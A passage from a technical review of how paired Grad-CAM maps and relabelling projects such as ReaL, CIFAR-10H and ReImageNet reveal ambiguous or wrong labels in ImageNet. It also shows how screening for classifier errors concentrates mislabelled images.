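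In the occlusion comparison, the fine detail of Guided Grad-CAM raised the rank correlation only from 0.254 to 0.261, so the added edges and textures barely improved the agreement. At 0.261, one method's ranking of patches accounts for about 7% (0.261 squared) of the variation in the other's. The test also considers one class score at a time, whereas a counted error depends on the difference between two scores. Two maps that each agree loosely with occlusion may represent that difference poorly.

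Later evaluations also often avoid the network's errors. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) observes that earlier studies tended to map the true class or to keep only images the network had classified correctly. If a map of the true class misses the object in a misclassified image, the fault may lie with the network rather than the mapping method. The paper maps the predicted class instead, partly because users in practice often have only the prediction. Paired maps are therefore mainly a tool for auditing labelled data, since the second map requires a recorded class.

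### Four patterns and their rival readings

The table lists four patterns that a pair of maps can show. Each pattern has several possible causes, and telling them apart usually requires information from outside the maps.

| What the pair shows | Causes it fits | What would decide |
|---|---|---|
| The maps mark two different objects | Both classes are present; or one marked object only resembles the class it supports | Whether each class name is true of something in the picture |
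| The maps mark the same region | The classes overlap; the label is wrong; or the network confused similar classes | What the object is, and whether both names can apply to it |
| The map for the predicted class marks the background | The network relied on a typical setting; a second valid object is there; or the map is misplaced | Whether that area contains the predicted class, and whether changing it lowers the score |
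| The map for the recorded class is diffuse or empty | The recorded object is absent; the network missed it; or the display removed the evidence | Whether the object is in the picture, and what the map's values were before removal and rescaling |

#### Two different objects

This pattern most naturally suggests that the label is ambiguous. The volcano photograph is one example, and the cluttered desk described earlier might be another. For everyday objects, it is easy to find out whether both classes are valid. Tsipras and colleagues asked annotators which labels applied to an image and, separately, which object was the main one. The first answer settles whether both classes are valid, and the second matters only if the label is meant to name the main object.

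A genuine error can produce the same pattern. The model that answered "desktop computer" for a scene with a mouse, a desk and a monitor might well produce a map that highlights the monitor. If the recorded class were "computer mouse", the map for that class could highlight the mouse. The two maps would then look just like a pair from a photograph with two valid labels.

#### The same region

When both maps cover one object, the predicted and recorded classes are usually different names for that object. This could result from a label error (the suspension bridge recorded as a pier), overlapping classes (a laptop that could also be a notebook computer), or a genuine classifier error (a bee-fly mistaken for a bee, if its recorded class were right). Different features in the same place can also produce identical maps, as the four-cell example showed.

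How likely each cause is depends on the class. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) found that 12.3% of the wildlife images in ImageNet-1k have a wrong label, but in "leaf beetle", the name of a particular family of beetles, the figure is 52%. Most of the mislabelled images in that class show other beetles sitting on leaves, many of them ladybugs, which have their own class. A network that answers "ladybug" for one of these is right but is counted as wrong, and both maps would probably cover the insect. A reader should therefore suspect a label error much more readily in this class than in "volcano".

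Identification can be difficult even for specialists. *Bugs in the Data* accepts two of the 50 images labelled "black-footed ferret", but the expert who worked with Kisel and colleagues accepted one.

Sometimes the predicted class seems to depend on one part of the object. In an example from *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, a ResNet-18 network labelled a tiger shark "hammerhead". The paper suggests that a user looking at the map may attribute the error to the tail's resemblance to a hammerhead. This is a useful hypothesis, but the tail could also be bright for other reasons, such as a general response to sharks that is strongest there. Hiding the tail and recording the scores for both classes would test the hypothesis more directly.

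#### Background for the predicted class

A map that highlights the water around a boat, or the leaves around an insect, suggests that the network used the setting as a shortcut. Before accepting this, the reader has to check whether something in the background is also a valid label. The sandbar looks like scenery to someone looking for the volcano named in the recorded label. In the desk photograph, the window shade is in the background but is also one of the valid classes.

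The Grad-CAM paper shows how to follow up such a suspicion, although the suspicious region in its example was on a person. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using pictures from an image search engine. It did well on validation pictures from the same source but was only 82% accurate on a gender-balanced test set. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network was labelling several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors.

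The maps alone could not show that gender was the cause, since a face can carry other cues. The team then counted the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added male nurses and female doctors while keeping the size of each class the same, and retrained the network. Its accuracy on the balanced test rose to 90%, and the maps highlighted more relevant regions. The maps helped the team decide what to count, and the counts and the retraining make the diagnosis convincing.

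#### A diffuse or empty map for the recorded class

In a network whose maps add up to the score, an empty map for the recorded class mostly repeats the information in the low class score. If a class has weights (−1, −2) in the earlier four-cell example, the two occupied cells hold −4 and −8, so the average, which is the score, is −3. Removing negative values leaves the map empty. The object may be absent, or it may be clearly visible and the network may have learned the wrong features for it.

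Some evidence links weak maps to absent classes. Selvaraju and colleagues drew maps for a network's five highest-scoring classes and rejected any class whose map peaked below a threshold. They counted a success when the brightest point fell on the right object, or when they rejected a class that was not in the picture. Grad-CAM succeeded 70.58% of the time and a rival method 60.30%. These percentages combine both kinds of success, so they do not measure how reliable the rejections were. The rejection rule also needs the map's values before rescaling.

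Medical studies describe weak or scattered maps on errors but provide few measurements. *Proof of Concept for Mammography Classification with Enhanced Compactness and Separability Modules* (2025) reports that one network confidently labelled some malignant cases "normal", and that the Grad-CAM maps for these cases showed no relevant activation. The meaning of an empty map depends on the class it explains. If the map is for "malignant", the lack of activation would fit a low score for that class. Evidence for "normal" may have no particular location, and rescaling can remove support that is spread evenly across the image. In the same study, another network's maps did show activation for malignant cases labelled "benign", so a missed cancer does not always produce an empty map.

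*CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (2026) examines four misclassified eye scans whose recorded class was choroidal neovascularisation, an abnormal growth of blood vessels beneath the retina. Their maps were less concentrated than those of correctly classified scans, with long, lobed or separate patches. The network's probability for its wrong answer ranged from 0.541 to 0.938, so the pattern was not confined to low-confidence predictions. The paper warns that it did not measure the locations and looked at only one recorded class. Four scans cannot establish that diffuse maps signal errors, and they offer no way to tell a wrong answer from a wrong label.

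In all of these cases the reader still needs to know whether the recorded object is in the image. It is rarely missing in ImageNet as a whole. Tsipras and colleagues found that no annotator accepted the recorded class for 150 of 10,000 images. The share may be much higher among predictions counted as errors, because a good network's prediction will often differ from a wrong label.

### Tigers recorded as tiger cats

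Visualisation can also expose label errors without explaining any class score. Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen (2025), in *ChannelExplorer*, present a tool that compares the feature maps of many images at once. For its scatterplots, the tool reduces each feature map $A$ to a single number:

$$S(A) = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^2}$$

Each image becomes a list with one number per feature map. The number is large when the map's pattern is strong, wherever it appears in the image. A method called UMAP places the lists as points on a plane, keeping similar ones close together where it can, and a clustering algorithm identifies groups.

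Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues loaded 50 images labelled "tiger cat", a striped domestic cat, into the tool and examined the layers of InceptionV3, a convolutional network. In the later layers, the images formed two clusters. One contained tigers, which have a separate ImageNet class. The separation became noticeable where some feature maps responded to one group and not the other. The researchers describe these images as mislabelled in the 2025 version and as potentially mislabelled in the 2026 journal version.

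A separate cluster does not always mean a wrong label. The same tool split "ox" into muskoxen and bulls, and "bison" into animals in cold and hot surroundings, which Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues treated as subclasses. They used the clusters to choose which images to open, then judged whether the labels were wrong by recognising the animals. Tigers were easy to recognise, but a cluster of ferrets would require an expert. Nine graduate students also tried the tool, but their tasks involved confusable classes, layers and feature maps, and none required finding a label error. The scatterplots become overcrowded beyond about 100 images per class.

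Other researchers had already found the tigers in other ways. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), which presents another visual tool, describes a user who starts from a table of confusions between classes. GoogLeNet, an older network, had classified 11 images labelled "tiger cat" as "tiger", and all 11 appeared to show tigers. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) found tigers in the class by examining prototypes, images that represent a network's typical ways of reaching a prediction. It also found leopard lacewing butterflies under "lacewing", an unrelated insect, and traced such mistakes to ambiguous search terms. Kisel and colleagues confirmed that tigers make up a significant part of "tiger cat" in both the training and validation sets.

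Mislabelled images in the training set can make paired maps less useful. A network trained on tigers labelled "tiger cat" can learn to raise the "tiger cat" score for pictures of tigers. The map for the wrong label may then mark the animal as cleanly as the map for "tiger". If the network predicts "tiger cat" for one of these mislabelled tigers, the prediction matches the recorded label and isn't counted as an error, so nobody draws the pair. Clustering can still reveal the mislabelled image because it compares the image with others that have the same label.

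Relabelling the tigers in ImageNet's "tiger cat" class would still leave the class ambiguous. WordNet has a second sense of "tiger cat", a wildcat of Central and South America, and Kisel and colleagues say that in everyday English the name more often means such wildcats than striped pets. The definition of the domestic kind also overlaps with that of "tabby", another ImageNet class. When a network's prediction differs from the label "tiger cat", the picture may therefore show a tiger with the wrong label, a wildcat that fits one sense of the name, or a pet that fits two classes. In each case, both maps are likely to highlight the striped animal.

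## Checking the label independently of the model's explanation

When both maps of a pair cover the same striped animal, someone still has to establish which class names apply to it. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, define ambiguity without reference to any classifier. Let $P(c \mid x)$ be the true probability that image $x$ belongs to class $c$, given everything visible in it. The image is ambiguous if

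$$P(c \mid x) > 0 \text{ for more than one class } c$$

An image is mislabelled if its recorded class has a probability of 0, and invalid if no class applies. One example is a program that looks for cancer in ultrasound pictures. A picture without enough detail for a diagnosis is ambiguous, because even an ideal expert could only give the probability of cancer. An implant may cause errors in a network trained on few pictures with implants, but it does not make the picture ambiguous, since an expert can still read it.

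A classifier's uncertainty is a poor guide to whether an image is ambiguous. Weiss and colleagues ran a standard classifier on the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and picked the 300 images for which its predicted probabilities were most evenly spread. They inspected these images and considered only 18 possibly ambiguous. The others included invalid images and clear digits that the classifier should have recognised. The inspection was subjective, but even if a few more digits were counted as ambiguous, they would still be a small minority of the 300.

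A photograph's label can be ambiguous for different reasons. An animal may be so blurred that nobody can tell whether it is a cat or a dog, or a desk may hold both a mouse and a keyboard, so that both labels are correct. Researchers have collected distributions of votes, which suit the first case, and sets of valid classes, which suit the second.

### Asking raters about classes that models propose

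In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) produced an early set of multi-class labels for the ImageNet validation images, called ReaL (reassessed labels). People can't consider 1,000 classes for every image, so the team used classifiers to draw up shortlists. Each image's shortlist contained the original label, each model's top answer, and any other class that a model scored unusually highly.

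"Are we done with ImageNet?" began with 19 models that proposed a shortlist of classes for human raters to check, and tested the shortlists on 256 images that five computer vision experts had labelled. Six of the models were enough to propose 97.1% of the classes the experts had accepted, and using only those six cut the average shortlist from 13 classes to 7.4. The experts had accepted only 28.3% of the six models' proposals, so the raters still had to decide which classes were correct.

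Beyer and colleagues kept the original label without human review for the 25,111 images where all the models agreed with it. They sent the other 24,889 to crowd workers, with five workers on each task. Workers saw up to eight candidate classes at once. For each class, they answered "yes" if they were 95% sure it was present, "no" if they were 95% sure it was absent, and "maybe" otherwise.

The team combined the raters' answers using a method by Dawid and Skene that estimates how often each rater errs and gives more weight to reliable ones. A simple majority vote did worse, recovering only 71.8% of the classes that the experts accepted. For images originally labelled as animals, the team also counted the original label as a sixth rater, because it indirectly drew on expert websites. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The team discarded the remaining 3,163 images, which had no accepted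 class.

The original label is among the accepted classes for 90.02% of the remaining images. Two classifiers, Noisy Student and BiT-L, scored slightly higher, at about 90.5%. If the raters were right, the predictions of the best models of 2020 matched something in the picture slightly more often than the original labels did.

With the shortcut for unanimous images, no human sees a mistake that the label and all the models share. Bäuerle, Neumann and Ropinski (2018) save effort in a similar way in *Classifier-Guided Visual Correction of Noisy Labels for Image Classification Tasks*. If a classifier is 92% accurate, a reviewer has to check at most the 8% of images where it disagrees with the label. This works if the network learns the right class despite some wrong labels, which they expect as long as most labels are correct. It fails for mistakes that are common enough for the network to learn,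 as may happen with the tigers labelled "tiger cat".

Reviewers can also miss classes in the images they do see. *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (2025) describes a format in which crowd workers choose the given label, one class guessed by software, both, or neither, so they cannot record a third class.

### Many votes per image

CIFAR-10H keeps people's votes on each image instead of reducing them to a single label. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) built it for *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, using the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. These images are only 32 × 32 pixels and belong to ten classes such as "cat", "dog" and "truck". They were chosen partly for their low resolution, because people make so few errors on sharp pictures with distinct classes that a small number of votes shows little.

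Each of 2,571 participants labelled 200 images by clicking one of ten class names for each, and the positions of the names varied between participants. An obvious image appeared every 20 trials as an attention check. The researchers removed 14 people who scored below 75% on these checks. The other 2,557 supplied 511,400 votes, or about 51 per image.

Suppose 30 of 51 people call a blurred animal a cat and 21 call it a dog. If "cat" is the only label, "dog" counts as an error. The distribution of votes, 59% to 41%, shows that "dog" is a defensible answer. The standard error of these shares is about 7 percentage points, so another 51 people might well split 33 to 18. A class with only one vote gets 2%, and that vote could be a stray click.

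Ordinary classifiers do not show how people's votes would divide among the possible labels for an image. Peterson and colleagues found images on which people and a strong network agreed about the most likely class but differed systematically on how likely the other classes were. Training networks on the human votes made them far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

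The design works less well for crowded scenes because each participant can choose only one class. A split vote could mean that people could not identify an object or that they chose different objects. CIFAR-10 pictures mostly show one object, but for an ImageNet desk scene the votes would not distinguish these two cases.

### Is the image unclear or the rater careless?

A split vote reflects an ambiguous image only if the raters understood the task and paid attention. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects. They distinguish five sources of problems: error, unclear instructions, items that nobody could label correctly, subjective questions, and differences in who the annotators are. Extra votes outweigh occasional errors, and a better definition can fix unclear instructions,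 but neither helps when a photograph is too blurred to label.

Asking the same person twice is one way to estimate the share of accidental answers, or slips. In *The Confusion is Real* (2026), a third of the images that participants labelled were repeats, and they changed their answer on 17% of those repeats. When participants checked their own work, they identified at most two slips per 100 images. At that rate, slips in either of the two answers would explain about 4 of the 17 percentage points. Participants may have overlooked some slips, but their answers to individual images also suggest that they were unsure. They called one picture of a boy "boy", "girl" or "woman", and 71% of them changed their answer when it came up again.

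Repeated labelling cannot show whether the uncertainty comes from the picture or the person. Someone who knows nothing about snakes may give a different answer each time they see a photograph, even if a herpetologist would identify the snake at once. Repeated labelling also misses consistent errors. Bäuerle and colleagues distinguish a slip on one image from a mistaken idea of a whole class, such as calling every goose a duck. A person with the mistaken idea will give the same wrong answer twice, and if most raters share it, even a large vote can show strong agreement on the wrong label.

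Better definitions can remove some disagreement. Giunchiglia and colleagues cite a car that annotators labelled both "sports car" and "convertible", which are separate ImageNet classes at the same level. They propose sorting objects by visible properties instead of by name. In a small test limited to musical instruments, two annotators applied this method to 191 pictures in nine categories and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Harvey and colleagues caution that annotators can agree because they apply the same wrong definition, so agreement does not establish that a label is correct.

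### ReImageNet

Volkov and colleagues relied on training and shared definitions instead of large numbers of votes. For their dataset, ReImageNet, seven annotators aged 16 to 50 relabelled all 50,000 validation images and marked objects with boxes. None was an expert in fine distinctions such as those between species, though some were dog or car enthusiasts. Before starting, they practised on classes chosen for their difficulty, and those who fell short received feedback and more practice.

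The project divided the 1,000 classes into 97 related groups, with a median of seven classes each, so that one person would see easily confused classes together. Before labelling a group, the annotator looked through its pictures, consulted references such as the nature site iNaturalist, and wrote a definition of each class in a shared table. The definitions follow the pictures, which can differ from WordNet's descriptions. For example, WordNet describes "ear, spike" as the grain-bearing tip of a cereal plant, but most of the photographs show corn.

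The annotator could accept, change or ignore up to five boxes that an object detector suggested for each image. The screen also showed the 20 classes that OpenCLIP ranked highest, with example pictures. Annotators could mark an object "Not sure" or state that the image contained no ImageNet class. If one class included another, they chose the more specific name and the software added the broader one, so every object labelled "agaric" is also labelled "mushroom". They marked both a part and its whole, such as a space bar and a keyboard.

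The researchers occasionally gave several annotators the same images without telling them, and compared the results. These checks exposed gaps in the guidelines, which the team revised during the work. At first, annotators had to mark every object. They found things only a few dozen pixels wide and recognisable only from context, so the labels depended on how long each person searched. Annotators now mark only objects that stand out on first viewing.

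A second pass over the images is still under way. Annotators apply the final guidelines and see suggestions from multimodal large language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text. Volkov and colleagues expect only minor changes to the current results:

| Valid classes in the image | Original label accepted | Original label rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 28,685 | 2,763 | 31,448 |
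| Several | 15,279 | 1,387 | 16,666 |
| None | 0 | 1,886 | 1,886 |
| All images | 43,964 | 6,036 | 50,000 |

About 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of the images have several valid classes, and 3.8% have none. The 12% includes the images with no valid class, where no label could have been right. Among the other 48,114 images, 8.6% of the labels are wrong. Incomplete labels are much more common than wrong ones. In 92% of the images with several valid classes, the original label is one of them.

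### Why estimates of multi-class images differ

Volkov and colleagues report that earlier projects found a smaller share of images with several classes: 14.9% for ReaL, 21.6% for Tsipras and colleagues (whose labels cover 10,000 images), 18.3% for Shankar and others, and 11.0% for Northcutt and others. They attribute their own higher figure to the original rule of marking every object.

The earlier methods also limited what annotators could find. In ReaL, the 25,111 images on which the models agreed with the label could not receive a second class, even if they showed other objects. The Northcutt labels cover only 5,440 images, and every image with several classes includes the original label among them. One would expect this from the "given, guessed, both or neither" format, because annotators could record two classes only by choosing "both".

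The percentages vary partly because they have different denominators. ReaL has 7,443 images with several labels, which is 14.9% of all 50,000 images, 15.9% of the images that kept a label, and about 30% of those that went to raters. The percentage also depends on which classes are included. In an earlier stage of the same work, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*) relabelled 625 classes, leaving out most wild animals, and found several classes in 37.9% of the images. Pictures of wild animals probably contain fewer other objects than pictures of rooms and streets.

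Scoring against a single label can distort comparisons between test sets. ImageNetV2 is a newer test set, collected to replicate the ImageNet validation set. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tested 315 models on both. Top-1 accuracy was 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2. When any valid class counted as correct, the gap shrank to between 0 and 11 points, and for 78 models it was less than one point. They conclude that much of the apparent decline comes from single-label scoring, because about 48% of ImageNetV2 images have several valid classes, compared with about 16% of the validation images.

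That conclusion depends on two sets of labels made by different procedures. If the annotators of ImageNetV2 accepted classes more readily, scores on it would rise for that reason alone. Anzaku and colleagues cite Shankar and others, who used 1,000 images from each set to estimate the shares of multi-class images at 34.4% and 30.0%. If the difference is that small, multi-class images would explain much less of the gap.

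In their other experiment, which does not depend on either set of labels, they pasted between two and nine objects cut from ImageNet photographs onto a black background. For each picture, they took as many of a model's top answers as there were objects. Models trained on single labels often ranked several of the pasted objects near the top, although results varied widely between models. A classifier's second and third answers can therefore name objects that are in the picture, even though top-1 scoring ignores those answers.

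### Scoring an answer against several classes

Beyer and colleagues count a model's top answer as correct if it matches any accepted class. Volkov and colleagues also treat classes such as "laptop" and "notebook computer" as equivalent. Let $L_i$ be the set of valid classes for image $i$, and let $E$ be the list of equivalent pairs. The full set of acceptable answers is

$$L_i^* = L_i \cup \{\, b : \{a,b\} \in E \text{ for some } a \in L_i \,\}$$

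If $p_i$ is the predicted class, the accuracy over a set of images $I$ is

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{|I \setminus N|}\sum_{i \in I \setminus N} [\,p_i \in L_i^*\,]$$

where $N$ contains the images with no valid class, and the square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false.

Kisel and colleagues changed one photograph's label from "sunglasses" to the set $L_i$ = {T-shirt, sunglasses, bubble}. If $E$ pairs "sunglasses" with "sunglass", $L_i^*$ includes "sunglass" as a fourth label. EfficientNetV2 answered "sunglasses" and scores 1. An answer of "bubble" would also score 1, although it would count as an error in top-1 accuracy on the original label. EVA-02 answered "snorkel" and GPT-4o answered "scuba diver". Both answers score 0 under the old and the new labels.

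How images without a valid class are scored affects the result. Volkov and colleagues leave them out, whereas Kisel and colleagues counted every answer on them as correct, which raises weak models' scores more than strong ones'. PaliGemma 2, the weakest multimodal model that Kisel and colleagues tested, scored 47.9% on the new labels but would have scored about 45.6% without these images. EVA-02 would have dropped only from 90.0% to about 89.6%.

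Multimodal models can also lose points because of how the question is asked. On a sample of 625 images, GPT-4o chose the original label 99.6% of the time when the three alternatives were random classes. This fell to 90.7% when the alternatives were classes that EVA-02 tended to confuse with the right one, and to 74.7% when all 1,000 classes were listed. Models also sometimes reply with a name that is not on the list. Kisel and colleagues found that GPT-4o did this for 5.3% of the images in their full set, and they used a text model to match these replies to the class name closest in meaning instead of marking them wrong.

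ReImageNet raises the score of GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, from 72.54% to 77.64%, but raises EVA-02's score only from 91.33% to 91.38%. Since GPT-5.4 answered in free text, some of its remaining errors may come from matching its answers to class names. EVA-02's small gain is harder to explain, because a third of the images now have more than one right answer.

### Matching a wrong label

Relabelling can turn correct answers into mistakes as well as the reverse. If the original label is wrong and the model repeats it, the answer counts as correct until someone fixes the label. On Kisel and colleagues' 31,250 images, EVA-02 scored 90.13% with the original labels and 90.04% with the new ones, but only 84.37% of its answers were correct under both. About 1,800 answers changed from correct to wrong, and about 1,770 changed from wrong to correct.

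We can also calculate from the figures how often EVA-02 and GPT-4o repeated a wrong label. An answer loses credit only if it matches an original label that the annotators rejected. They rejected 2,972 labels on images that had some valid class. EVA-02 gave the rejected label on about 61% of these images, and GPT-4o on about 38%.

EVA-02 learned from ImageNet's training images, whose labels came from the same process as the validation labels, so it probably learned some of the same mistakes. The ReImageNet results fit this explanation. On images with one valid class and a wrong original label, GPT-5.4 is correct 46% of the time and EVA-02 36%, although EVA-02 is far better overall. Some of the rejected labels may be right, which would mean fewer repeated mistakes.

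A classifier can also learn which of several valid classes ImageNet tends to record. Beyer and colleagues compared models with a hypothetical classifier that picks one of the valid classes at random. Random picking would match the label "desktop computer" 29.9% of the time, because most of these pictures also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Noisy Student matched it 71.1% of the time. A model could beat random picking on one class simply by favouring that class, but the best models beat it across the 253 ambiguous classes, which suggests that they had learned patterns in how the images were labelled.

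### Where the new labels may be wrong

All of these projects except CIFAR-10H showed annotators classes that models had suggested. The suggestions help people notice objects, but they may also influence which labels people accept. Kisel and colleagues collected some evidence on this when they gave annotators a second look at the 2,972 images whose original label had been rejected in the first pass. For each image, they showed the annotators the original label, the new label, and the answers of GPT-4o and another model, in random order and without saying where each came from.

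GPT-4o had given a valid answer that differed from the new label on roughly half of these images, about 1,500 in all. In about half of these disputed cases (52.6% where the first pass had found one class and 49.5% where it had found several), the annotators replaced their label with GPT-4o's answer or added it. Although they were careful and trained, they had evidently missed or misnamed a good deal. The sources were hidden, so the annotators could not defer to GPT-4o by name, but they could still have accepted a suggestion because it seemed plausible. The study had no comparison group that looked again without suggestions, so it cannot show how many of the changes were corrections and how many were due to persuasion. The images were also among the hardest in the set, and the share of labels changed would probably be lower elsewhere.

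Suggestions to raters matter more when they come from the model under review. VGG-16, the network used in the four published examples of paired maps, was one of the six models that supplied classes for ReaL. Its top answer was therefore on the shortlist for every image sent to raters, which ensured that they judged the answer but also suggested it to them. ReaL labels are therefore not fully independent of VGG-16, although they do not depend on its explanation maps.

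Beyer and colleagues report that ReaL is similar in quality to the original labels for fine distinctions between species, and that measuring progress on these may require experts. ReaL also counts the original label as a vote on animals, which makes it less independent of the labels it is meant to check. The ReImageNet annotators could consult reference photographs, but a mistake in a shared definition affects every image of the class. All the annotators had a European background, and Volkov and colleagues mention the abaya, a loose robe, as a class outside the annotators' experience.

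Accepting any valid class makes the scoring lenient, because a model gets full credit for naming a minor object even if it would have misidentified the main one. Volkov and colleagues tested this by cutting out each object and classifying the pieces separately. In about 10% of the images, models failed on the largest object but recognised another one. Cropping removes helpful context, though, so some of these failures would not occur on the full picture. On full pictures, extra valid classes did not make the task noticeably easier. EVA-02 scored 91.5% on images with one class and 92.3% on those with six or more, perhaps because crowded scenes are harder to classify.

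A set of valid classes can also hide doubt about a single object. Two ImageNet photographs show a white cream on someone's skin. Volkov and colleagues thought the cream in the first was body paint, which is not an ImageNet class, because of the stripes on the person's face and a background that looks like a festival. In the second, the person is on a beach, and the annotators kept the label "sunscreen". Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that the cream could be either substance in both pictures. If the valid classes for the first picture leave out "sunscreen", a classifier gets no credit for answering "sunscreen", even though a record of many people's votes might have shown that the answer was defensible.

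## How much of a list of errors is really label trouble

A good model usually predicts a different class from a wrong label, so wrong labels are overrepresented in any list of counted errors. Their share among the images for which people draw paired maps is therefore well above the 12% that ReImageNet found in the whole validation set.

Guo measured this effect with failure screens, which keep only the images that one or more models get wrong, called survivors. The study built several hundred screens from 103 public classifiers, ran them on the 50,000 validation images, and used ReImageNet to decide which labels are wrong. Excluding the 2% of images with an unsure annotation, 11.1% of labels are wrong overall.

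### Why selection concentrates wrong labels

Let $\pi$ be the share of wrong labels in the whole set, $f$ the share of all images that survive the screen, and $c$ the share of the wrongly labelled images that survive it. The share of survivors with a wrong label is then

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

The product $\pi c$ is the share of all images that have a wrong label and survive the screen. Dividing it by $f$ gives the share of survivors that have a wrong label. If wrongly labelled images survive more often than the average image, $c$ is larger than $f$ and the screen raises the share of wrong labels.

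The strictest screen keeps an image only if all 66 classifiers in a group trained on ImageNet's own labels fail on it. It keeps 1,892 images, or 3.8% of the total, and 61% of those have a wrong label. Rearranging the relation gives the share of wrongly labelled images that the screen keeps, $c$ = 61% × 3.8% / 11.1%, or about 21%. For correctly labelled images, the share is 39% × 3.8% / 88.9%, or about 1.7%. The screen is therefore more than 12 times as likely to keep a wrongly labelled image as a correctly labelled one.

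Even so, this screen misses almost four-fifths of the wrong labels, because at least one of the 66 networks predicted the wrong label for each of those images. The networks probably learned some of these mistakes from the training labels, as EVA-02 seems to have done.

Screening with a single model selects for wrong labels much less strongly. Of the images misclassified by ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 76% accuracy, 28% have a wrong label. Guo also gives the share for AlexNet, the weakest of the 66 networks, and for the most accurate one, a transformer called BEiT v2. The last two columns of the table follow from the relation above.

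| Who gets the image wrong | Share of all images | Wrong labels among them | Share of wrongly labelled images included | Share of correctly labelled images included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 18% | 71% | 40% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5% | 28% | 58% | 19% |
| BEiT v2 | 11.6% | 42% | 44% | 8% |
| All 66 networks | 3.8% | 61% | 21% | 1.7% |

From AlexNet to BEiT v2, the chance of an error on a correctly labelled image falls by a factor of five, while the chance of contradicting a wrong label falls by less than half. Better models therefore have shorter lists of errors, but a larger share of each list is label trouble.

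### What remains when every network fails

Even among the survivors with correct labels, most are not the hard images that such a screen is meant to find. Of all the survivors, 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so a network may have named a different one. Only 11% are correctly labelled pictures of a single object for which no network names a class that is present. In the remaining correctly labelled survivors, about 2% of the total, some network presumably gave an equivalent name, such as "notebook computer" for "laptop". For 71% of the survivors, at least one of the 66 networks named something that ReImageNet's annotators found in the picture.

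Guo compared the screen with a common method of looking for label errors, which ranks images by how little probability the networks give the recorded class. When this method was used to pick as many images as had survived the screen, 58% of its picks had a wrong label and 77% had also survived the screen. A list of images that every network gets wrong is therefore close to what a label-error detector would produce.

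The figures depend on which relabelling is used. Under ReaL, 69% of the survivors have a wrong label instead of 61%. Much of the difference arises because ReaL rejects more labels to begin with, 15.7% of the total. Wrongly labelled images are still about 12 times as likely to survive as correctly labelled ones, so the selection is about equally strong under both relabellings.

ReImageNet and ReaL agree much less about individual images. Both reject 3,008 labels, but ReImageNet alone rejects another 2,402 and ReaL alone another 4,448, so they agree on fewer than a third of the labels that either rejects. They also disagree about the apparently clean cases. According to ReImageNet, roughly 240 of the 1,892 remaining images are correctly labelled pictures of a single object. Only 41 were left when Guo also required the recorded class to be the only valid one in ReaL.

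### Estimating the share from the error rate

On ImageNet, the length of the list predicts the share of wrong labels fairly well. For screens that use one model, Guo's fitted curve is approximately

$$\theta \approx 1.07\,\pi f^{-0.57}$$

with $\pi$ and $f$ written as fractions. VGG-16, the network behind the four published pairs of maps, gets about 30% of the validation images wrong, so the curve puts the share of wrong labels among its errors at about 24%. If someone drew four of its errors at random, the chance that at least one had a wrong label would be about two in three.

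The share of wrong labels also rises when one model has to fail on several random crops of an image. It grows by a factor of about 1.5 each time this requirement halves the number of images left, compared with 1.34 when the halving comes from adding models. Guo tested the curves on screens built from two families of classifiers not used in the fit, and the predictions were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points for each family. This is good evidence that the pattern holds for new models, but all the images came from ImageNet's validation set.

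The curve can fail badly when a screen restricts the possible answers. ImageNet-A is a set of photographs that ResNet-50 networks misclassified when limited to 200 classes. Guo applied a similar rule to the validation images of those classes, where 6.5% of labels are wrong. The rule kept 2.3% of the images. The curve predicted that 60.4% of these would be mislabelled, but the measured share was 24.1%.

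With all 1,000 classes allowed, the same rule kept 6.9% of the images, and 28% of those had a wrong label, close to the prediction. Restricting the classes to 200 cut the list to a third of that length without raising the share of wrong labels. The restriction removes confusions with the other 800 classes, and these confusions seem to be about as common for correct labels as for wrong ones.

CIFAR-10 departs from the curve in the other direction. Only 0.8% of its test labels disagree with the most common human vote, yet about half the images that pass the strictest screens are mislabelled. One of these screens kept 13 images, 7 of them with a wrong label. Networks rarely fail on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, so few of those images end up in the list. The numbers are small, but they show that a dataset with few wrong labels can still produce a list of errors in which many labels are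 wrong.

On ImageNetV2, it is unsettled whether the curve predicts too little or too much label trouble, because the result depends on who checks the labels. All 66 networks failed on the same 726 images. In a human relabelling by Anzaku and colleagues, 67% of those images had a wrong label, compared with a prediction of 46%. Two multimodal models judged the share to be 53%, compared with a prediction of 58% from the curve that matches their standard.

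### Two published sets of hard images

Researchers often build difficult benchmarks by collecting images that a model gets wrong, then clean them up by hand. ImageNet-Hard contains 10,980 images that CLIP, the model on which OpenCLIP is based, could not classify correctly in any of 324 zoomed crops. About half came from the ImageNet validation set, and Guo could check most of those against ReImageNet. For 32% of the images checked, none of the benchmark's accepted answers is correct. The benchmark's makers had removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated the remaining noise at 14.7%, but did not say how they arrived at that figure.

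Collecting a strong model's errors on such a set selects for label problems a second time. Of the errors that the best of Guo's 103 classifiers made on the ImageNet photographs, 51% were on images where none of the accepted answers was correct.

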